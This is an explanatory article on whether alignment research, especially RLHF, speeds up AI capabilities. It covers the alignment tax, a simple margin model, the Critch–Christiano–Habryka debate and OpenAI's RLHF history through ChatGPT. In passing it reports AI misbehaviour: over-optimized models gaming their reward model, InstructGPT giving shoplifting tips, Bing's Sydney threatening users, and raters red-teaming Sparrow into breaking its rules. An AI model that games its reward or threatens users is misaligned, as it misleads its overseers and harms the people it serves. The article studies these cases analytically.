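# Capability externalities of research aimed at competitive alignment

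## What the concern is and where it came from

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Many alignment researchers hope to prevent a catastrophe in which very capable systems pursue goals nobody wanted and humans can no longer correct them. Some of their research also makes AI more useful, easier to sell or quicker to build. This side effect is called a capability externality, after the economic term for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.

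The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Critics say the method helped turn language models into a mass product and so brought dangerous AI closer.

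That charge combines three questions: whether the method made models more useful, whether other people would have developed it anyway, and whether the safety benefit outweighed the harm of speeding up progress. The answers can differ. A method might make models far more useful but speed up progress very little, because a rival was a few months from the same idea. A large enough gain in safety might also justify a real speed-up.

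### Competitive alignment and the alignment tax

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defines alignment narrowly. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want. He described the danger of a world where machines do almost all the important thinking, as if every human had ten bad employees. Opting out would be hard because, if handing work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, anyone who refuses falls behind those who accept. Refusal only works if nearly everyone refuses together.

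The risk comes from whatever systems people deploy, so a technical solution has to be one that less careful developers will also adopt. They may reject an expensive safety method that a careful developer might accept. A lab that builds nothing is safe itself but does nothing to make other labs' systems safer. Christiano and like-minded researchers therefore aimed at competitive alignment, meaning methods that leave aligned systems about as cheap and useful as unaligned ones, so that developers would adopt them without being forced to.

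The gap they wanted to close is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of ensuring a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative, and counts developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If alignment would destroy all of the system's performance, the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI.

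Christiano describes two ways to deal with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can agree to accept it and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Competitive alignment research aims to reduce the tax, which would require much less of governments and rival firms than agreeing to accept it.

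The tax can also be negative, when alignment makes the system better at its job. This is the ideal case for adoption, since developers will then align their systems out of self-interest. But a negative tax is by definition a gain in usefulness, which is what critics object to, so this line of research attracts the complaint more than others do.

The bet rests on a doubt that anyone could hold AI back for long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed an early version of this doubt in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes and disputes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He concluded that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up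 the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the rest. In AI safety, this idea is usually called differential progress, which means advancing safety more than dangerous capabilities.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or delayed some commercially promising kinds of nuclear technology. If that is right, slowing AI is a more realistic alternative than advocates of competitive alignment assume.

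Nielsen also points out how hard it is to say whether a technology is defensive or offensive. Some well-informed people tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, on the grounds that it would help against the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would put it on that list today.

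### How safety work can speed up AI

Alignment research can advance capabilities most directly by improving performance. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions may let a small model do what previously took a large one, and a tool for finding faults inside a neural network may help engineers build the next network. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) expected companies to use interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, to speed up their own development work over the following decade.

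Safety work can also make AI easier to sell and deploy. A model with impressive abilities may be close to unsellable because it ignores requests or insults customers. Fixing these problems adds little to what the model could do in principle, but it lets a company charge much more for the model and use the revenue to help pay for a bigger one.

A successful product also draws in money and talent. Investors see what is possible, rival companies start or expand their own projects, and students change fields. This may well be the largest of the effects, but it is the hardest to trace to one method, because the product's price, interface and timing also contribute to its success.

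Only the first of these routes involves the model's own abilities. Making a chatbot more polite does not in itself bring it closer to escaping human control. The claim that politeness brings danger closer assumes that it makes the chatbot more useful, that usefulness increases revenue, and that revenue funds further research, and each of these assumptions is open to dispute.

The relevant measure for every route is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If a company would have developed the same method six months later, the safety researchers who developed it first are responsible for six months of its effects and for any later consequences of having those effects early.

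### A simple model of the trade

Let C be the date at which AI reaches some dangerous level of capability, and A the date at which alignment methods are good enough for AI of that level. The safety margin is C − A. It is positive if the methods arrive first and negative if they arrive late. Now suppose that a project brings A forward by *a* months and C forward by *c* months. The new margin is

(C − c) − (A − a) = (C − A) + (a − c)

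and so the project widens the margin only if *a* is greater than *c*. Only counterfactual months belong in *c*: acceleration that others would have produced on the same schedule doesn't count. The same goes for *a*.

In an example with invented numbers, dangerous capability is 120 months away and adequate alignment is 132 months away, a margin of minus 12 months. A new training method brings alignment forward by 5 months and dangerous capability by 6, compared with a world where nobody ever finds it.

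| Invented case | a | c | New margin, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would have found the method | 5 | 6 | −13 |
| Rivals would have produced 4 of the 6 months of acceleration, and none of the safety benefit | 5 | 2 | −9 |
| Rivals would have produced two-thirds of both effects | 1.7 | 2 | −12.3 |

Defenders of safety research often answer this charge by saying that someone else would have done the work anyway. The bottom row shows the limit of that reply. If rivals would have supplied the safety benefit too, the same discount applies to *a* and *c*, so the project matters less but the sign of the result stays the same. The reply can turn a harmful project into a helpful one only if rivals were likely to reproduce the commercial part and neglect the safety part. Even in the favourable case, alignment arrives nine months late, so a project can pass the test without coming close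 to solving the problem.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats A and C as independent, whereas many alignment researchers expect to learn most from models close to the dangerous level, since weaker ones may not show the failures that need study. If so, earlier models also bring earlier alignment. Say that each month taken off C takes *k* months off A as well. The condition then becomes a > (1 − k)c, and with *k* at one half the top row of the table turns from a loss into a gain, 5 against 3. With *k* close to 1, speeding up AI would cost almost nothing. That is hard to believe if some of the work is slow conceptual thinking, in which one generation of ideas has to mature before the next can start. Thousands of new researchers in the final year could not compress that part. (A related argument, about overhang, holds that progress held back now may arrive later in a rush.)

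The model also uses a single date for danger, as though only one developer mattered. If a popular product brings ten more companies into the race, an alignment method has to reach all of them, including the most careless, and any agreement to slow down has to satisfy more parties. A project could therefore pass the test of *a* against *c* for the leading lab and still leave the world worse off.

There is also no good way to measure the two quantities. Investment figures and test scores give some evidence of acceleration, but the value of *a* depends on how hard alignment is, and researchers disagree widely about that.

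### Warnings before ChatGPT

The worry is older than ChatGPT. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) discusses how each of 29 research directions might raise or lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. In a September 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Andrew Critch talked about research areas that commercial incentives might leave unsolved.

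In a November 2020 post, Critch scored ten research areas by how much new contributions to each would help prevent an existential catastrophe, and called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability got 8 out of 10. Preference learning, which includes RLHF, got 1, as did research on keeping systems reliable when conditions change after training.

Critch's reasoning was largely commercial. He expected companies to use preference learning mainly to model consumers well enough to make products they would use and advertisements they would click, so firms had their own reasons to pay for it. On his scale of neglect, preference learning had fallen from 5 out of 10 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, and he predicted 0 by 2030. Reliability was similar, because technology companies can't roll out AI products without it. Critch then extended the argument to alignment in general, arguing that progress there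 "hastens the pace" at which companies deploy powerful systems and so leaves society less time to negotiate treaties on the use of AI.

In the model's terms, Critch's complaint was at least as much about a small *a* as about a large *c*. He thought the worst dangers would come from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and that aligning one system with one user does little about those. A reader who thinks individual misaligned systems are the main danger can accept everything Critch wrote about commercial incentives and still give alignment a much higher score. Christiano argued roughly this in the comments, saying that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, fewer competent systems will do things that nobody wants.

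The two also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they wait for a fixed level of reliability, so research that makes AI more reliable mostly brings the release date forward and leaves the released product no more reliable than it would have been. Christiano proposed that companies trade several qualities off against each other. In a made-up example, a firm might release a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to ten. The research might change the scores at release from five each to seven for reliability and three for speed, so the public would get a more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability outweighs the other qualities so heavily that one can roughly treat it as the only factor.

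Christiano and Critch were both arguing from intuition about how firms behave, and the answer probably varies by product. Companies routinely ship consumer software with known faults, which fits Christiano's view, while self-driving cars are closer to Critch's. Critch claimed that contributing to reliability research had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate, but he still recommended learning about it. He did not tell people to avoid it on the grounds that it might shorten timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI can transform or endanger society.

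Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more specific charge against RLHF in early 2023. Replying to Christiano, he wrote that he had spent the previous two years telling people that the method was removing an obstacle to commercialization. He said the main question in those conversations was whether it did. He recalled Christiano making an efficient-markets argument: if the lack of RLHF were the obstacle, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it. He also recalled advocates of the work saying that it might well not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with any later claim that someone else was bound to do it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do RLHF eventually, and thought the value came from doing it early.

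Critch's prediction has a date on it, whereas Habryka wrote his account from memory after ChatGPT had succeeded. Habryka said he might have some details wrong, but that part of the argument had taken place online.

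## Reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, 2017 to 2022

Habryka thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. RLHF is one method of post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a language model after pre-training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns only to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. It may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

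### How the method works

OpenAI's recipe for language models begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to a range of prompts. The model then writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and paid labelers rank them by preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people could compare two things much more consistently than they could give each an absolute score. Rankings also produce a lot of data, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

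Next, the researchers train a reward model on these comparisons. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The gap between the scores of two answers, A and B, gives the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

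loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down almost three times as hard as it would have pushed them the other way had the labeler picked A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because the loss depends only on the gap.

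The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person has to read these answers, which keeps the method affordable. But the reward model is only a rough copy of the labelers' taste, and a language model trained hard against it will find answers that score well and read badly. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

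R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used in 2022, this is 0.09 points of reward.

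### From backflips to customers' requests

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and took it up when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated judgments, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that using real people's judgments would make a more compelling demonstration. With colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, he trained software agents to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without seeing the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one.

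On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of agents that could see the true score. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned to play some Atari games well, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, which have no obvious scoring rule, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues' safety argument was that designers often can't write down what they want, and that a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that earns a high score without satisfying anybody. They saw learning the goal from people as a step toward fixing this.

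In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the early GPT models, helped Christiano build a prototype that applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language. It used LSTMs, a kind of neural network older than the transformers in today's language models, and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time and in 2018 started a larger team to work on the problem. Christiano had hoped for a language version in the first half of 2018, but the team didn't publish its first results until September 2019.

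In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human judgments to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. On two tasks that involved continuing a story in a given style, labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time after just 5,000 judgments. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 judgments, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, perhaps because copied text is easy to check for accuracy, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary.

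A bug in the same project reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty while the researchers slept. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

Three years before ChatGPT, Ziegler and colleagues called their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". Their capability motive was that imitation alone left mistakes that training on feedback might correct, especially in dialogue. Their safety motive was that future schemes in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, for instance by debating each other, would need language.

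Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), returned to summaries with better data. The team collected judgments in large batches, gave labelers detailed training and answered their questions in a chat room. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

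The same project measured what happens when a model is trained too hard against its reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This is relevant to the team's safety argument. A false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but the team expected more capable future systems to make subtler and more serious mistakes.

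Christiano has recalled that the team polished this result until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this effort split off into a separate team, which Ryan Lowe came to lead. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over his team. The production work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped train it. The data covered about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations, 33,000 with ranked answers and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website.

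By 2022, the safety argument for RLHF was close to the idea of competitive alignment. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on current systems shows which methods work, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use RLHF as a building block. They also wanted a low alignment tax, because a method with a high one "might not see adoption". Both they and Stiennon's team discussed the wider effects of their work, including misuse, and Stiennon's team also discussed job losses. In those discussions, neither team mentioned that the method might speed up AI progress.

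### What labelers preferred, and to what

The best-known result in the InstructGPT paper is that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That share fell to 71% when every request to GPT-3 began with added text, the best that two of the researchers found after searching for an hour each.

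Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, cites the small model's win in *What just happened?* as evidence that supervised fine-tuning could not have replaced RLHF. Referring to the chart at the start of the paper, he mistakenly describes the 175-billion-parameter model it beat as a GPT-3 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The chart does use a supervised model of that size as its baseline, and shows how often labelers preferred other models' outputs to that model's. But the model that the small one beat was plain GPT-3, which the chart plots separately. The small model had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the large one through neither, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from RLHF.

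Measuring what RLHF adds beyond imitation requires comparing it with supervised fine-tuning at the same model size. Ouyang and colleagues found a clear order from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a good prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF. So RLHF did add something, but the size of the gain is less certain. They report that InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against a baseline that appears to be the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. It should have won more often against prompted GPT-3, which ranked lower, but it won 71% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the order is probably more reliable than the exact figure.

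RLHF also used more human labour than supervised fine-tuning, because it added rankings to the same kind of demonstrations. A fair test would spend that extra labour on more and better demonstrations for the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run such a test for summarization but found it too expensive. Their supervised models were a weak baseline because they had learned from summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Their feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the advantage for the larger of the two models.

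The supervised model is also the better comparison for the commercial question. OpenAI was already letting customers try an earlier InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations, and most of the study's prompts came from those customers. Without RLHF, the company would probably have kept improving that version instead of selling plain GPT-3. The 85% figure measures the effect of all post-training on GPT-3, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect.

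RLHF used far less compute than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second sustained for a day. RLHF took 60, under 2% of that, and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. This is a negative alignment tax, and a company could also read the conclusion as business advice.

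Some of the improvements matter for safety. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. This advantage disappeared without that request, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, the team had prioritized helpfulness to the user, even for harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave practical tips.

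Ngo's wider complaint is that a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have written very similar papers. That seems mostly right about the engineering, and it is what one should expect from competitive alignment. The measurements of over-optimization and toxicity look more like safety work, but they are a small part of the effort.

### What the training cost in test scores

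Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests, and they called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed pre-training into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on next-word prediction with GPT-3's original data while it learned to score well on the reward model. They called the models trained this way InstructGPT. The table gives scores for prompts that included a few worked examples.

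| Test | GPT-3, 175B | Supervised, 175B | RLHF without the remedy, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

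Mixing pre-training updates into fine-tuning recovered most of the losses and only slightly reduced labeler preference. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and still could not reverse the losses.

The remedy worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. The DROP score then fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under RLHF, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8, so much of the loss came with fine-tuning of any kind. Customers rarely ask for anything like DROP. Question answering and classification made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A method can therefore lower scores on standard tests and still give a company a much better product.

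### Usefulness and underlying ability

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, yet it scored far below GPT-3 on all four tests in the table. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, but someone who knew how to prompt GPT-3 could get more out of it. So it makes sense to distinguish between a model's usefulness, meaning what an ordinary user gets from it, and its underlying ability, meaning what a skilled and patient person could get from it. The hour that the two researchers spent on GPT-3's prompt raised its usefulness without changing the model.

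The mathematics of the drift penalty gives some reason to think RLHF works mainly on usefulness. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the model that would earn the highest possible reward after the penalty:

π_best(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, that the good answer earns one more point of reward, and that β is 0.2. The ratio of good answers to bad ones is then multiplied by e^5, or about 148. It rises from 1:99 to about 148:99, so the good answer now appears about 60% of the time. An answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

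This doesn't prove that RLHF leaves ability unchanged. The starting model gives almost no text a probability of exactly zero, and a long series of slightly better choices can produce text that it would hardly ever have written. The 2017 agents began with no skill and learned everything from feedback, so in their case RLHF clearly did create ability. Language models are different because pre-training has already taught them so much.

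OpenAI tested whether RLHF made GPT-4 more capable by giving the model exams written for people. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its ability on exams came mainly from pre-training, and RLHF did not significantly affect it. On multiple-choice questions, the versions before and after RLHF did equally well on average. This is fairly good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge or exam skill. But multiple-choice questions favour the version before RLHF, because it only has to pick a letter. Writing an essay or a long program would depend much more on staying on task.

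The distinction also gets weaker as models do more on their own. A skilled user can get good work out of an unhelpful chatbot one request at a time, but a model working unattended for hours needs to follow instructions reliably to do the job. Evidence that RLHF barely changed exam scores in 2023 therefore counts against the claim that it directly made models more dangerous at that time, but shows little about how much it helped to sell them or to make later systems work as agents.

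Post-training has changed since then. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a simpler method that fits the language model to human preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The method matched or beat RLHF with PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. By 2025 and 2026, developers were also using reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This training needs no human preferences and can greatly improve a model's results on hard problems, so the GPT-4 finding about RLHF does not apply to post-training in general.

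## How much ChatGPT owed to human feedback training, and how much it sped up AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone could talk to a language model. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any consumer application before it. About 13 million people visited on an average day that month, more than twice as many as in December.

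The case against RLHF relies heavily on ChatGPT's launch. It requires that RLHF caused ChatGPT's success and that this success brought dangerous AI noticeably closer. Habryka and Christiano argued over both claims in early 2023.

### What was new about ChatGPT

Habryka argued that OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since 2020 without causing anything like the reaction to ChatGPT, and that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between the two. He thought much of RLHF's commercial value came from control over what a model says. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying controversial things, and writing example dialogues to steer a model away from all such statements would be a lot of work. He also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by then, excluding Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

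Christiano answered that several things had changed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a considerably stronger model than the original GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public, whereas earlier versions were tools for software developers. OpenAI had also made it very easy to try. Most people hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 already was, or how much language models had improved since, so they saw several years of progress at once. He believed supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

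Habryka's claim that RLHF was the "only difference" can't be right as stated, because ChatGPT also had a new base model and a chat format, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim. As with InstructGPT, the fair comparison is with a version trained by supervised fine-tuning, with the same base model and web page but no RLHF.

The nearest thing to that comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold to developers. Text-davinci-002 had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 had RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests and called the differences real but modest. Others in the discussion had noticed more. One had found text-davinci-002 unconvincing in a few small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT plainly better on the day it came out. Another was struck mainly by how well ChatGPT kept track of a long conversation, though that may have come from a larger context window (the amount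 of text a model can take into account at once) rather than RLHF.

### WebGPT, the forerunner

OpenAI had run a better-controlled comparison the year before. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, most of which went into training a reward model. The researchers then used the reward model for reinforcement learning, and also to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers that the supervised model wrote to each question.

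Labelers preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the supervised model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 supervised answers 68% of the time, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues therefore did not use reinforcement learning in the models for their main tests. They also found that carefully tuning the supervised model was enough to close much of the gap they first saw between it and the reinforcement learning model. Other comparisons of this kind may also overstate the benefit of RLHF, since researchers tend to put less effort into the baseline than into the new method.

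Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many more demonstrations supervised fine-tuning would have needed to catch up. Under the formula that reward models use, a 58% win rate corresponds to a gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 points of reward. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the supervised model's score by about 0.13 points, so closing the gap would take about 2.5 doublings, or 5.6 times as many demonstrations. That is some 28,000 more, compared with the 16,000 comparisons that trained the reward model. The estimate extrapolates the trend well beyond the data, and a demonstration probably takes longer to produce than a comparison. Still, it suggests that supervised fine-tuning could have reached the same quality at a higher cost, which OpenAI could have afforded.

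Picking the best of 64 answers was too expensive for a free product, because it would have multiplied the cost of every reply. Reinforcement learning builds some of the same benefit into the model without adding to the cost of a reply, so the 58% may understate how much it mattered to a service with 13 million daily visitors.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. As he understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher on the team called the product "WebGPT minus the Web" because OpenAI had dropped the unreliable browser. If so, OpenAI already had question answering and human feedback working together in 2021. Over the following year it added a better base model, a chat format and a public release. These additions are close to Christiano's list.

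### Chatbots without reinforcement learning

Google had a capable chatbot ten months before ChatGPT, and had built it without reinforcement learning. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a model with 137 billion parameters that learned from crowdworkers' ratings. The workers marked replies as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe, and the model learned to predict their marks. In use, it drafts several replies, discards any that it rates as too likely to be unsafe, and ranks the rest by

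3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that mark. The researchers also used these predictions to pick 800,000 good turns of dialogue out of 2.5 million, and then fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The finished system gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time. They thought that a model with pre-training alone might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well.

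LaMDA's training differed from RLHF only in the last step. Google used LaMDA's predicted ratings, which are equivalent to a reward model's scores, to select text, while OpenAI used its reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. So companies would probably still have trained chatbots on human judgments if every alignment researcher had stayed away from RLHF. Google already had a score to train against and could have added reinforcement learning later.

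However, Google did not open LaMDA to the general public before ChatGPT appeared. That may mean that the decision to release mattered more than the training method, as Christiano's account implies. It may also mean that Google couldn't trust what the model would say, which would fit Habryka's account. Thoppilan and colleagues do report that LaMDA was still well below human level on safety and on making claims that known sources support.

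Meta was less cautious and put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on the open web in August 2022. It was also trained without reinforcement learning, and it never caught on. Evidently, a free chat page was not enough to make a chatbot popular. But BlenderBot 3 also had a weaker base model than ChatGPT, so its failure doesn't show that the lack of RLHF was the cause.

The best evidence for Christiano's view came a few months after the argument. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, without a reward model. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, judges found the resulting model's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time.

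LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and in 6 out of 10 test chats it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style and format for answering.

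The 65% includes ties, and LLaMA was a different base model from OpenAI's, so pre-training may explain part of the result. The researchers were also working after ChatGPT had shown what a good assistant sounds like. Their training data still reflected human preferences, since the Stack Exchange answers were selected partly by user votes. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a pleasant chatbot required reinforcement learning.

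LIMA was less reliable on sensitive or hostile prompts. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 in which the user meant harm. Zhou and colleagues warn that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that a hostile prompt or an unlucky sample can often produce a poor answer.

### Bad answers and the Sydney comparison

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones. One participant in the argument between Habryka and Christiano guessed that RLHF improves good answers fairly little and does more to prevent bad ones. If so, tests on ordinary questions would miss most of RLHF's commercial value.

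DeepMind measured both kinds of performance on a single base model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, including bans on threats and financial advice. Some raters chose the best of several replies, while others tried to get the chatbot to break a particular rule. The researchers used the results for supervised fine-tuning on replies that raters had liked and that broke no rule, and for reinforcement learning.

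Both methods made the chatbot break fewer rules than Chinchilla with a carefully written prompt. The best system on both measures combined reinforcement learning with picking the best of eight replies, and raters got it to break a rule in 8% of their attempts. But when the researchers rewarded only the replies that people preferred, the chatbot broke more rules. So whether reinforcement learning provides the control that Habryka had in mind depends on what developers reward.

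Sparrow also did no better than the earlier versions on some of the rules that matter most to a company's public image, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of data, because they limited raters' exposure to upsetting material. On factual questions, when the supervised model cited evidence, raters found its answer plausible and supported 57% of the time. A reinforcement learning version that picked the better of two replies reached 68%, but the prompted model, with no fine-tuning, reached 70%.

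*What just happened?* quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, as later saying of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But he was comparing Sparrow with "raw networks", which had no post-training, and Christiano would agree that those make poor chatbots.

Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally provided the missing comparison between RLHF and the next-best method. In February 2023 the company released a Bing chatbot that went by the name Sydney in some conversations. It threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, the next-best method had produced something no company could sell, while RLHF had produced ChatGPT. Ngo later made the same comparison, but stated as fact that Sydney had no RLHF.

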